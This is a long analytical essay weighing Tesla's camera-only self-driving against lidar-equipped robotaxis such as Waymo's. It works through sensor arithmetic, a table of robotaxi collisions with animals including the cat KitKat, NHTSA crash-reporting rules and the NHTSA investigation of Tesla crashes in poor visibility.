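Musk once favoured radar. In a July 2016 post, he praised it because, unlike lidar, it "can see through rain, snow, fog and dust" (Teslarati, 2016). When an analyst asked him in February 2018 why he avoided lidar, Tesla was using radar and ultrasonic sensors alongside its cameras, according to Axios' *Musk* (2018). He was then arguing that cars could do without lidar, which is a weaker claim than that they need only cameras.

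In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would drop radar from the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in the United States, as IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* recounts. Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep radar, but he overruled them, according to Electrek (2025). Tesla dropped the ultrasonic sensors in 2022.

Tesla has never sold a car with lidar, but it has driven test cars with lidar on the roof. Klender (2024), in *Tesla Model X testing mule spotted with LiDAR rig*, collects sightings from 2020, 2021 and 2024. Such a rig supplies "ground truth", measured distances that engineers can use to check what the network inferred from the cameras. In May 2024 Musk wrote that Tesla didn't need lidar "even for that anymore", which implies that it once did, but the Model X with the rig was seen some months later.

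### People drive with their eyes

At Tesla's Autonomy Day in April 2019, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand", said that anyone relying on it was "doomed", and compared the sensors to a set of expensive appendices, according to Jalopnik's *Why Elon Musk Shouldn't Dismiss Lidar*. He explained his reasoning more fully in February 2022, arguing that the road system suits eyes and brains, so a general solution to self-driving will need "silicon neural nets & cameras", according to Benzinga's *Lidar Vs. Cameras In EVs*.

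This argument is better than it may sound, because if people can drive using sight, images must contain enough information for driving, at least to a human standard. A car with cameras can also watch every direction at once, and its driving isn't impaired by fatigue or alcohol, so it could see slightly less well than a person and still crash less often. Musk drew that conclusion in 2018, when he said that cameras alone could make a car "superhuman" (Futurism, *Elon Musk Calls Out LIDAR Tech as “A Crutch” in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018).

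Some researchers agreed that cameras could do lidar's job. InsideEVs' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Calls Lidar 'Fool's Errand,' Other Experts Agree* describes work at Cornell University in which two cheap cameras behind a windscreen produced 3D data almost as precise as lidar's. The method relies on nearby objects shifting more between the two images than distant ones. With cameras half a metre apart and 30 pixels per degree, the top of a kitten 28 metres away shifts by about 31 pixels, and the road visible just behind it by about 27. Software can measure that four-pixel difference by day, but it has to match the same patch in both images, which is harder at night because grey fur on grey tarmac shows very little detail.

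Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, answered the argument in a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School in the summer of 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) transcribes the passage, which begins 16 minutes in. Dolgov grants that human drivers are a "proof of existence", and that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching human performance or building an assistance product. For a car meant to be far better than a person, he says, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Potter quotes this as a remark about "camera vision setups". Those words do not appear in the transcript, but it is obvious from the context that Dolgov is referring to such systems.

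Dolgov's claim concerns the shape of a curve, so it helps to write one down. Let $E$ be the effort a company has put in, and $m$ the share of hazards its cars still miss:

$$m = m_0 + \frac{k}{E}.$$

The term $k/E$ shrinks with more data and better training, while $m_0$ is a minimum set by the sensors. If $m_0$ were zero, ten times the effort would cut the misses to a tenth. This matches Dolgov's "exponential ladder of nines", on which each step, such as from 99% to 99.9% reliable, takes about ten times the work of the one before. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports this part of the talk and notes that Musk calls it the "march of the nines".

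In a hypothetical comparison, a camera-only company improves quickly but cannot get below 1%, while a company using lidar starts badly but can get down to 0.1%.

| Effort | Missed with cameras only | Missed with lidar added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 2% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.14% |

At an effort of 10, the camera-only company is ahead and improving fast, and its results so far give little indication of where its floor is. Dolgov warns against choosing a technology at that point by assuming that early progress will continue at the same rate. But the same table also shows why an outsider can't easily tell whether Tesla is close to a floor or still far above it.

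In the earlier example, roughly 300 cars in Austin met about 100 cats a week in the dark. Two million Cybercabs driven the same way would meet some 670,000 a week. They would hit 6,700 of them if they avoided 99%, and 670 if they avoided 99.9%. According to the post that Musk answered in 2025, cars hit 5.4 million cats a year in the United States. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or about 600,000 miles for each cat hit, so human drivers covering the Cybercabs' distance would hit about 4,900 a week. On these rough figures, the Cybercabs would have to avoid slightly more than 99% of cats to match human drivers. The example of human eyesight supports Musk's argument up to that rate, but gives no evidence about reaching 99.9%.

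Waymo's evidence for a minimum level of sensing is suggestive. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Axios reports that Waymo, when training its models, found visibility far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios. The comparison isolates the effect of the sensors, but it measures the software's perception, and better perception doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

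Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) goes further and treats the miles as proof that cameras "aren't enough". The miles can't prove that, because the cars also used lidar and radar. They do show that a car with all three can perform well. By the figures Electrek cites, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers would have had. The Electrek article puts Tesla's robotaxi crash rate at about three times the human rate, even with safety monitors in the cars. The two companies also differ in maps, routes and years of practice, so the gap between them doesn't show how much lidar helps.

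### Lidar as a local maximum

On the February 2018 call, Musk described lidar as a crutch that would drive companies to "a local maximum" that they would struggle to leave. In a better-known remark in 2022, he called it a "seductive local maximum", Benzinga reports. The term comes from optimisation. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will reach the top of some hill, but perhaps not the highest one, and can't get to a higher one without first going down.

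Lidar can't read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, so every company has to solve vision anyway. "We have to solve passive optical extremely well," Musk said on the same call, as quoted in AutoRacing1's *Tesla loses another $675 million in Q4, its biggest quarterly loss yet*. A company with lidar gets a working demonstration sooner, so it has less reason to solve vision. On this view, lidar becomes unnecessary once a network can interpret images well enough.

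Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes and a flooded road lend this some support, because more lidar would probably not have prevented either problem.

The prediction has held up poorly. Waymo was serving about half a million paid trips a week in August 2026. It also makes serious use of vision, using a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

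Lidar may also speed up the work on vision. RJ Scaringe, chief executive of the electric-car maker Rivian, argues in Stratechery's *An Interview with Rivian CEO RJ Scaringe About Building a Car Company* that lidar and radar help identify distant blurs in camera images, and that the network learns to interpret such blurs better as a result. A lidar recording could also be used to correct night-time labels that wrongly mark the kitten as road. Tesla used its own test rigs for much the same purpose.

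Musk argues that lidar brings fast early progress but limits how good a system can eventually become. Dolgov says this is true of cameras instead.

### Which sensor wins?

In August 2025 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in an interview that achieving superhuman safety with cameras alone would be very difficult in the near term, though possible "at some point in the future", according to a report on Webull. Musk replied in a post on X, reproduced by Teslarati, that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." He asked "which one wins?" if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. He added that this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, and that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

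The question matters if each sensor gives only a yes-or-no output. With the earlier miss rates of 30% for the camera and 5% for the lidar, and independent errors, a car that brakes when either sensor detects something misses only 1.5% of kittens. But if the camera raises a false alarm every 10 miles and the lidar every 20, that car also brakes unnecessarily three times in 20 miles, compared with twice using the camera alone. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect something has almost no false alarms, but it misses about a third of kittens, which is more than with the camera alone.

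Engineers mostly reply that the software doesn't have to choose between sensors, because it combines their evidence before making a decision. Dolgov says Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other". Each has its own encoder to interpret its readings, and the system merges the results. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Sensor Fusion Encoder" that does this over time. Scaringe thinks the dispute dates from older, rule-based systems, which fused sensor data late, after drawing a separate conclusion from each sensor. He said this on the Decoder podcast, as transcribed in Stumpf's *Rivian Says Not To Rule Out Lidar In Future Models* (2025).

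The engineers' position has general support, because software that knows how reliable a reading is can always give it no weight, so an extra reading, correctly weighed, can't make its decisions worse on average. But a network that trusts a misaligned or dirty sensor too much can do worse than one without it, and processing more data takes time on the car's computer. Tesla's radar may well have made its software perform worse in 2021. Musk's statement that removing the radars made Teslas safer is plausible for the coarse units of that time, though he gave no figures, and it is little evidence about modern lidar.

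Cameras can also produce conflicting data, for example when one faces glare and its neighbour doesn't. Scaringe points out that the software already has to manage signals of different quality from several cameras. Removing sensors because their data conflict would therefore mean removing cameras too.

Musk's example stopped being true within three months. *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025) reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to selected users on 12 November 2025. Waymo withdrew from freeways a year later because of the closed lanes, but it did not mention conflicting sensors in its account of the earlier construction-zone incidents.

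### Cost and scale

Musk's 2019 description of lidars as "expensive appendices" was fair at the time, when one could cost tens of thousands of dollars. His larger point was about volume. On an earnings call in October 2024, he said Tesla was making about 35,000 "autonomous vehicles" a week, when Waymo's whole fleet was under 1,000 cars (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Cheaper sensors allow more cars, which record more of the rare events most needed to train a network.

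Lidar's price has since fallen sharply. In October 2025 Scaringe put it at "a couple of hundred bucks". Rivian's hardware chief, Vidya Rajagopalan, put it at a few hundred dollars at the company's autonomy event that December, according to Jalopnik's *Rivian Shows Why All Autonomous Vehicles Should Have Lidar*. James Philbin, who runs autonomy at Rivian, told Levin (2025) that lidar was "comparable to a front-facing radar in price", as reported in *This Upgrade Could Make The Rivian R2 Fully Autonomous—Eventually*.

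These statements give the going rate for lidar. Rivian declined to disclose what it pays for the lidar in its R2, according to a report carried by Self Driving Cars 360. The prices are also for a single forward-facing unit, whereas a Waymo carries four or five. Contrary Research (2025) gives a 2024 estimate of $12,700 for all the sensors on a fifth-generation Waymo, compared with $400 for a Tesla.

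Spread over 200,000 miles, the extra cost of Waymo-style sensors comes to about 6 cents a mile, a large addition to the 20 cents that Musk has given as the Cybercab's operating cost. A single $300 lidar would add 0.15 cents. For two million Cybercabs, the Waymo-style sensors would cost about $25 billion extra and the single lidar $600 million. Cost is therefore still a good reason not to copy Waymo's 2024 hardware, but a poor reason to leave out one forward lidar, which would cover the road where the kitten is sitting. Dolgov adds that Waymo has cut its costs sharply with each generation, so anyone betting on today's prices is betting on "a number that has a fairly short shelf life".

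The evidence for Musk's argument from scale has been mixed over the past two years. The 35,000 cars a week were customers' cars whose drivers had to supervise them. In October 2026 Tesla still had hundreds of driverless cars, while Waymo had more than 4,000. Lambert reported that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week that month, but that Waymo drove seven times as far nationally. Musk's rivals concede more of his argument about data. Scaringe says Tesla has the biggest data-gathering fleet in the world, and that a company using the same approach could catch up only by building millions of cars. He gives this as one of his reasons for choosing a different approach.

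### What other carmakers chose

Rivian planned to start adding lidar to its R2, a crossover priced at about $45,000, at the end of 2026. Philbin said at the launch that "cameras alone can handle most autonomy tasks most of the time," but that full autonomy also has to work "on a moonless night." Scaringe is less absolute, calling lidar a cheap way to cover the cameras' weaknesses "until cameras can become meaningfully better," and he expects the choice of sensors to keep changing.

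Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, dropped lidar, saying that lidar data "can't contribute to the AI system". This contradicts Scaringe, but both may be right about their own networks. A company that trains mainly on video from cars without lidar has few examples from which its network could learn to use lidar data. Rivian plans to collect those examples with its customers' cars.

Li Xiang, who runs another Chinese carmaker, Li Auto, defended lidar on grounds close to the subject of Musk's post. He said in January 2025 that Musk would have kept a lidar at the front as well if he had driven on China's highways "deep in the night". CleanTechnica's *Li Auto CEO Thinks Autonomous Cars Need Lidar in China* (2025) summarises his argument as a concern about hazards that cameras struggle to pick up. AutoX, a Chinese robotaxi company, had already changed its mind by 2019, having deployed a camera-based system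 in 2017 and later added lidar.

### How much the kitten post settles

In October 2026, after 15 months of Robotaxi and five years without radar, Musk posted that Tesla was still working on seeing low-contrast animals at night. This is unusually good evidence because Musk had the most to lose by admitting it, and it counts against any claim that Tesla had already solved vision. However, it is only one point on Dolgov's curve, which isn't enough to locate the floor.

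The earlier arithmetic suggests that a camera cannot detect a kitten on a dim street in time at 35 miles per hour. That limit disappears at 20 miles per hour, so it depends on the car's speed as well as the camera.

The kitten is a difficult case for Musk's argument about sensor contention. If the lidar returns a cluster of points where the camera finds only tarmac, the sensors disagree exactly as Musk described, and in this case the car should usually rely on the lidar. The post also weakens the cost argument. In the earlier illustration, running 24 hours instead of 19 saved about 4 cents a mile in fixed costs, which adds up to many times the price of one lidar. But Tesla would also have to redesign the car and retrain the network, and it would get the saving only if the lack of lidar is what keeps its cars from running at night.

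A car could still be safer than a human driver without lidar. Safety comparisons mostly count injuries to people, so a camera-only car could hit cats as often as human drivers do and still injure far fewer people. At 438,000 miles a week, the Austin fleet would kill or injure a cat about every ten days if it hit them at the human rate worked out above.

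## Animals that driverless cars have struck

Between July 2025 and July 2026, Tesla reported one collision between a Robotaxi and an animal, and Waymo reported at least nine. Tesla's happened in daylight, and most of Waymo's happened at night. Darkness explains few of them, because a car can hit an animal in several ways. It may never detect an animal in its path, it may detect one that runs out too late to stop, or it may lose track of one that goes under or beside the car while it is stopped. Better night vision helps mainly in the first case.

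The table lists the collisions with enough published detail to suggest what went wrong.

| Date and place | Company | Local time | Speed | Animal | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2023, San Francisco | Waymo | about midday | 23 mph | dog | ran out, too late |
| September 2025, Austin | Tesla | 1:08 p.m. | 27 mph | dog | ran out, too late |
| September 2025, Austin | Waymo | 2:45 a.m. | 16 mph | domestic animal | ran out, too late |
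| September 2025, Austin | Waymo | 11:34 p.m. | 26 mph | domestic animal | ran out, too late |
| 27 October 2025, San Francisco | Waymo | 11:40 p.m. | 5 mph | cat (KitKat) | lost under the car |
| 30 November 2025, San Francisco | Waymo | 8:17 p.m. | 20 mph | dog | possibly not detected |
| January 2026, Del Valle, Texas | Waymo | 3:02 a.m. | 49 mph | raccoon | ran out, too late |
| May 2026, Burlingame, California | Waymo | 1:03 a.m. | 48 mph | deer | ran out, too late |
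| May 2026, Los Angeles | Waymo | 1:15 p.m. | 28 mph | domestic animal | ran out, too late |

### Tesla's dog in Austin

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA, and the tracking site Platform Aeronaut republishes the reports. Its *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) gives Tesla's account of the September 2025 collision. A Robotaxi in the centre lane of a three-lane street was approaching a green light when a dog ran into the intersection from the right. The car slowed and steered left, then kept slowing as the dog approached. The dog ran into the bottom of the front right bumper, which pushed it into the path of a van in the next lane. The dog reappeared behind the van, ran away from the street, then turned and ran back. The car carried a safety monitor but no passengers.

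The cameras evidently detected the dog, so lidar would probably have made little difference, though the report doesn't give the detection distance. With the half-second delay and firm braking assumed in the earlier examples, a car needs about 18 metres to stop from 27 mph. A dog running at 8 metres per second would take 1.5 seconds to cross 12 metres of intersection, and in that time a car at 27 mph would travel about 18 metres. On those assumptions, firm braking when the dog first came into view might just have been enough, and the car may have braked too gently. Steering left gained little because the dog was running that way too, but the van blocked the other side.

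### Animals that run out

Waymo's cars struck two domestic animals in Austin in the same month, both at night on narrow streets with parked vehicles on each side. According to Platform Aeronaut, one car's front right tyre hit an animal that came out from in front of a parked vehicle at 2:45 a.m., and the other collision, at 11:34 p.m., involved an animal that came from behind a parked vehicle.

No sensor on the car could have helped much when an animal ran out from behind a parked vehicle. Suppose the animal runs at 5 metres per second, and the car's path is 2 metres wide and begins 1 metre beyond the parked vehicle. The animal enters the path 0.2 seconds after it appears and leaves it after 0.6 seconds. A car travelling at 26 mph will hit it only if the car is between about 2.3 and 7 metres away when the animal appears. The car travels 5.8 metres during the half-second delay before braking,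 which leaves it little more than a metre to brake in at most. Slowing down beforehand works better. At 16 mph, the range of distances that lead to a collision shrinks from 4.6 metres to 2.9, and the car would hit nearly 40% fewer of these animals.

On faster roads, an animal is less likely to run out from behind a parked car. Platform Aeronaut includes Waymo's report on a raccoon that ran into the road from the left in Del Valle, near Austin. The car slowed but still hit it. Platform Aeronaut also describes a deer that ran out from the right in Burlingame, south of San Francisco. At these speeds, the car needs about 50 metres to stop. Lidar or a thermal camera might have detected either animal on the verge before it ran, giving the car time to slow. However, Waymo's reports don't give the animals' positions when the cars first detected them.

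Daylight doesn't prevent this kind of collision either. In Los Angeles, an animal ran from the kerb as a Waymo was crossing an intersection, and the car slowed for it, according to Platform Aeronaut. In the 2023 case, a Waymo with a safety driver on board killed a small dog that had run off its leash from a homeless encampment, Fortune (2023) reported. In its clearest statement on these collisions, Waymo said its system "correctly identified the dog" as it came out from behind a parked vehicle but could not avoid hitting it, according to CarExpert.

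### KitKat and the space under the car

KitKat was a cat who lived at Randa's Market, a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Late on 27 October 2025, a Waymo stopped outside to pick up passengers. According to Waymo's crash report, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, KitKat sat down partly under the car's front right corner while the passengers were boarding. A pedestrian crouched and reached for him, and he moved further under the car. When she stepped back onto the pavement, the car drove off and its rear right tyre hit him. He died soon afterwards.

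Waymo first said publicly that a cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", according to Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site. But security footage published in December shows that KitKat had already been under the car for about 25 seconds, Mission Local reported. Waymo had sent NHTSA the fuller account in November. In The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), Waymo spokeswoman Katherine Barna said the company left the pedestrian out of the statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. That does not explain the claim that the cat darted under the car as it pulled away. Other early accounts were also unreliable. Kinship's *Waymo Hits San Francisco Dog Weeks After Killing Beloved Bodega Cat* describes an anonymous complaint to the city that placed KitKat on the pavement when the car hit him.

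Two witnesses told Mission Local that KitKat sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before going under it. The car's short-range lidars and cameras could probably have detected him there, but they could not detect him once he was underneath. Barna confirmed that Waymo's cars have no sensors in their undercarriage, and the car's body blocks the roof lidar's view of the road below. Tesla's cars have the same blind spot because their cameras point outwards.

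That left only the software's record of where he had gone. Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Mission Local that driverless cars lack "object permanence" and immediately lose track of anything that goes underneath them. That is too strong as a general claim, because tracking software commonly keeps a hidden object in its records for a short time. But 25 seconds is a long time to keep such a record, and Waymo does not appear to have explained what its software did with the record of him.

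A simple calculation shows why the record is worth keeping. Let $q$ be the probability that a cat would have left by the time the car is ready to go, and $s$ the probability that the sensors would have detected it leaving. If they have detected nothing, the probability that the cat is still there is

$$P = \frac{1-q}{(1-q)+q(1-s)}.$$

With $q$ at 50% and $s$ at 90%, this comes to 91%, far above the 5% at which stopping was worthwhile in the earlier example. The car could wait, sound its horn or ask a remote employee for help. Undercarriage sensors, which the shop's owner and the pedestrian have proposed, would show more directly whether an animal is under the car.

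The pedestrian, Meg Brigman, was another clue that something was wrong. She had tried to coax KitKat out, and she told The New York Times that a human driver would have stopped to ask if everything was all right. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies driverless cars, said that Waymo's software is good at predicting people's physical movements but probably couldn't recognize someone crouching to look under the car as a sign of trouble. This is consistent with Barna's account that the car left once Brigman had moved out of its path.

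### The dog that may have been in plain view

On 30 November, a Waymo carrying a family hit a small unleashed dog near Scott and Eddy streets in San Francisco. It had been dark for more than three hours. In its report, on Platform Aeronaut, Waymo said only that the front right side of the car struck a domestic animal in its lane. When reporting on other animals, Waymo usually mentions that they ran out or that the car slowed, but here it mentioned neither. According to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, a passenger wrote on Reddit that the dog "was rolling around in the street" and estimated its weight at 20 to 30 pounds.

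If the passenger is right, the car's sensors could have detected the dog. A car doing 20 mph needs about 11 metres to stop. At that distance, with the 0.1-degree spacing used earlier, a dog lying down, 20 centimetres high and 60 centimetres long, would return roughly 300 lidar points per scan, compared with the kitten's 18 at 28 metres. The lidar may therefore have recorded the dog, and the software may have misclassified it or failed to respond. But the dog could also have rolled or run into the lane at the last moment, and Waymo has not published its recording.

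The dog suffered severe pelvic injuries and its family had it put down, according to Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail report. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Hits a Dog In San Francisco, Reigniting Safety Debate* (2025), the passenger doubted that a human driver would have avoided the dog, but said a human would have reacted differently to "a 'bump' followed by a car full of screaming people".

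### Most of the collisions came after 10 p.m.

The table includes seven Waymo collisions since September 2025, and Platform Aeronaut lists another, at 11:18 p.m., that Waymo reported in July 2026. Seven of these eight happened after dark. Six happened between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., the hours when Tesla's Austin service was closed after it cut its hours in August 2026. Three of those six happened between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., when the service was still closed in late October.

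Waymo doesn't publish the share of its miles that it drives between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. If it were a third, collisions with animals would be six times as frequent per mile in those hours as during the rest of the day. If the risk per mile were actually the same at all hours, there would be only about a 2% chance of six or more of the eight collisions happening in that period. The true share is probably smaller, which would make the difference larger.

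Cats, raccoons and deer move about more at night, and most of these animals ran out in front of the car, so the difference may not come from the sensors. Closing early would have prevented those collisions as well as any caused by poor detection. It is a crude remedy, but for pets it doesn't require knowing which failure is most common.

### What the crash form leaves out

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which sets the reporting rules, defines a crash as an impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Companies have five days to report a strike on a "vulnerable road user", but that term covers only people. Animal collisions usually fall under the property damage rules, which give companies until the middle of the following month to report. The usual threshold is $1,000 of damage, but smaller amounts also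 count if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved.

A stray kitten is nobody's property. If it also leaves no mark on the car, the order arguably doesn't require a report.

The form has an entry for "Animal" but doesn't separate cats from dogs, and Waymo generally writes "domestic animal". The injury field covers only people, so it can't be used to count dead animals. In KitKat's report, that field is filled in as "No Injured Reported", although he died according to the narrative.

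The narrative is therefore important, but it is one of three items that a company may claim as confidential. Tesla at first withheld its narrative about the dog, so Electrek could report little more than the time, the word "Animal" and an entry describing the car as "Stopped", which is hard to reconcile with the reported 27 mph. Tesla released the text in March 2026, and *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) covered it in May along with other narratives Tesla had made public. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a redaction in the public data shows only that a company has asked for confidentiality, not that NHTSA has agreed.

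The company also has to learn about a collision before it must report it. A complaint or news report is enough, but there may be neither when a car runs over a cat on an empty street. Injuries can also come to light later. According to Platform Aeronaut, after a car run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, hit a dog in 2025, the owner mentioned no injuries at the scene. Abrasions and a possible cracked rib were later alleged in an email.

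### Nine collisions against one

In the interview, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and claimed that Tesla had solved the problem of detecting kittens at night. Ghanamma notes that he gave no data. The raw totals seem to support him on Waymo, whose cars have had at least nine collisions with animals, including six with domestic animals. Tesla has had one, which involved a car with a safety monitor.

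Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, and the site Humanoid Liability gives 96 million through June 2025, so Waymo's cars drove about 175 million miles in the year between. They had one reported animal collision per 19 million miles, and one with a domestic animal per 29 million. With only nine reported collisions, the true rate for all animals could plausibly be anywhere from one per 10 million miles to one per 43 million.

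Electrek reports that Robotaxis drove 250,000 miles from their launch to early November 2025. One collision in that distance is nearly 80 times Waymo's rate, but this exaggerates the rate because the period ends soon after the collision. Adding the 380,000 driverless miles that Tesla had announced by July 2026 lowers Tesla's rate to at most one collision per 630,000 miles. This is an upper limit because Tesla's monitored cars also drove an unpublished number of miles over the winter and spring. A single collision is consistent with a true rate anywhere from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high.

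The mileage figures therefore don't support Musk's comparison, but they don't establish that Tesla is worse either. Until May 2026, Tesla's cars without monitors stopped running in mid-afternoon, so they did little driving at the hours when Waymo hit most of its animals. Tesla also reported a collision with a dog that ran away afterwards, and a company that left out such cases would have a lower count. NHTSA warns that the reports can't be used to compare manufacturers because they aren't adjusted for fleet size or mileage.

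Counts over longer periods include incidents reported under different rules. Pictures of Cats' *Waymo Faces Scrutiny Over Animal Collisions and Accountability Concerns* (2025) reports at least 14 Waymo collisions with animals by December 2025, five of them fatal. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an article from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, companies had to report even very minor incidents until the order changed in 2025, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

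### Do human drivers hit more?

Driverless cars probably hit fewer animals than human drivers do, but there is no reliable figure for the difference. At the rough rate worked out earlier, one cat for every 600,000 miles, human drivers covering Waymo's 175 million miles would have hit about 290 cats. Waymo reported hitting six domestic animals of all kinds. Some of that gap may come from better driving, but some must come from cats that nobody reported, and the estimate itself may be far too high or a poor fit for city streets.

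Insurance claims are better documented. The 1.8 million claims a year for animal collisions amount to about one per 1.8 million miles, roughly ten times Waymo's rate, but deer are much less common in the cities where Waymo mainly works. Claims also omit collisions that don't damage the car, including some collisions with cats. IIHS says that about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, and the proportion for small animals is surely higher. The New York Times says human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, but calculating a rate would require a matching mileage figure, which is missing.

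California requires a driver who damages property, which legally includes pets, to stop and try to notify the owner. New York requires drivers who injure a dog or cat to stop and look for its owner or a police officer. In a driverless car, there may be nobody to do this. Waldron reported for Mission Local that after the November collision in San Francisco, Waymo told the passenger it was sending staff to find the dog's owner and offer veterinary help.

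### The reaction to KitKat's death

Neighbours built a memorial outside Randa's Market with candles, flowers and cans of cat food, and it nearly doubled in size within days. Waymo sent its sympathies and promised to donate to a local animal organisation. Mission Local reported that speakers at a press conference outside the shop on 4 November called for local control of driverless cars. The head of a local branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents professional drivers, was among the speakers. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, wanted counties to be able to vote on banning the cars, according to The Washington Times (2025).

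Despite the protests, state regulators allowed Waymo that same month to extend its driverless testing to the Napa Valley, Sacramento and San Diego. Brigman still supported the company, but she wanted it to add sensors under its cars and a way for bystanders to communicate with them. Bystanders who notice a problem are currently supposed to scan a code on the car, which opens a web page with contact details, but this would have been little use in the seconds before the car left.

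Even so, hitting one cat brought Waymo international headlines, a political campaign and weeks of questions about the accuracy of its first statement. When another Waymo car hit the dog in November, reporters immediately connected the two collisions. A company could reasonably decide that a few late-night fares aren't worth that risk, especially if its fleet is small and has only recently begun running without monitors. Musk has added to Tesla's risk by calling Waymo's cars pet destroyers, because people will judge Tesla by that remark the first time one of its driverless cars is filmed killing a cat.

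## What regulators are asking of camera-only cars

In their articles on Musk's post, Potter and Popa linked it to three official proceedings: an NHTSA investigation of Teslas that crashed in poor visibility, a New Jersey bill on sensors for driverless cars, and a European Union decision on FSD (Supervised). All three concern cars that rely on cameras, but none deals directly with small animals in the dark.

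### NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in which the cars were using Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it widened the investigation to 3,203,754 cars and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened this stage, counts nine crashes and lists six more recent incidents for analysis. One of the nine, in November 2023, killed a pedestrian. In June 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) reported that Tesla had settled a case brought by the daughter of a woman killed in 2023 by a Tesla using FSD, probably in the same crash.

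The alleged defect is that the software fails to detect when its cameras are degraded and to warn the driver in time. In mid-2021, when Tesla began dropping radar, it developed a system to detect such degradation. It began work on an update to that system in June 2024, the day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

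In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, in which the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. There may be others, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying these crashes consistently.

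NHTSA's summary of the first stage also mentions photon counting, which Tesla described on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for a technical description of photon counting, the hardware and software versions that use it, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. Tesla's answers could provide the evidence for photon counting that is missing from Musk's posts.

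The letter contains 24 numbered requests. In one, NHTSA asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of camera-only systems. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but NHTSA does not describe the document's contents in the letter. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

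NHTSA also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had affected how many real hazards the software missed. Needless braking and missed hazards both depend on the software's threshold for braking, which also determines whether a car brakes for a faint grey patch that could be a small animal.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. For an incomplete answer, NHTSA could seek fines of as much as $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million in total. The investigation was still open in early October, when Potter wrote about it.

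### Does the investigation overlap with the pet problem?

NHTSA's definitions count against Potter's view that the investigation "overlaps directly" with the pet problem. The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", and a footnote gives darkness as an example of something that headlights may clear. NHTSA used the same footnote in its letter to Tesla during the first stage. Because the footnote says "may", a street that headlights do not light well enough could still qualify, but NHTSA's examples of reduced visibility are glare, fog and airborne dust.

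NHTSA also asked for the maximum distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare, but did not list darkness. It did not specify the size of the object either, so even a complete answer might not cover animals as small as a kitten.

Fog and a grey kitten also cause different kinds of failure. In fog, every object loses contrast at a rate that depends on its distance. If $V$ is the distance at which only 5% of an object's contrast remains, an object at distance $d$ with original contrast $C_0$ has a contrast of

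$$C = C_0 \times 0.05^{d/V}.$$

In fog with a visibility $V$ of 100 metres, an object 28 metres away keeps 43% of its contrast and one 60 metres away keeps 17%. Lane markings, kerbs and other cars all fade together, so software can recognise fog from the whole image. Glare is also easy to recognise in principle because it washes out a large part of the frame.

A grey kitten on a clear night covers about 170 of the 5.4 million pixels in a frame, or 0.003%, and the rest of the image looks normal for that street at that hour. Software that checks only for fog, glare or a dirty lens would correctly report that the cameras were working normally, and the car could still run over the kitten.

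An earlier warning would not help a Robotaxi either, because it has no driver to warn. The letter covers only FSD (Supervised) and its earlier beta versions.

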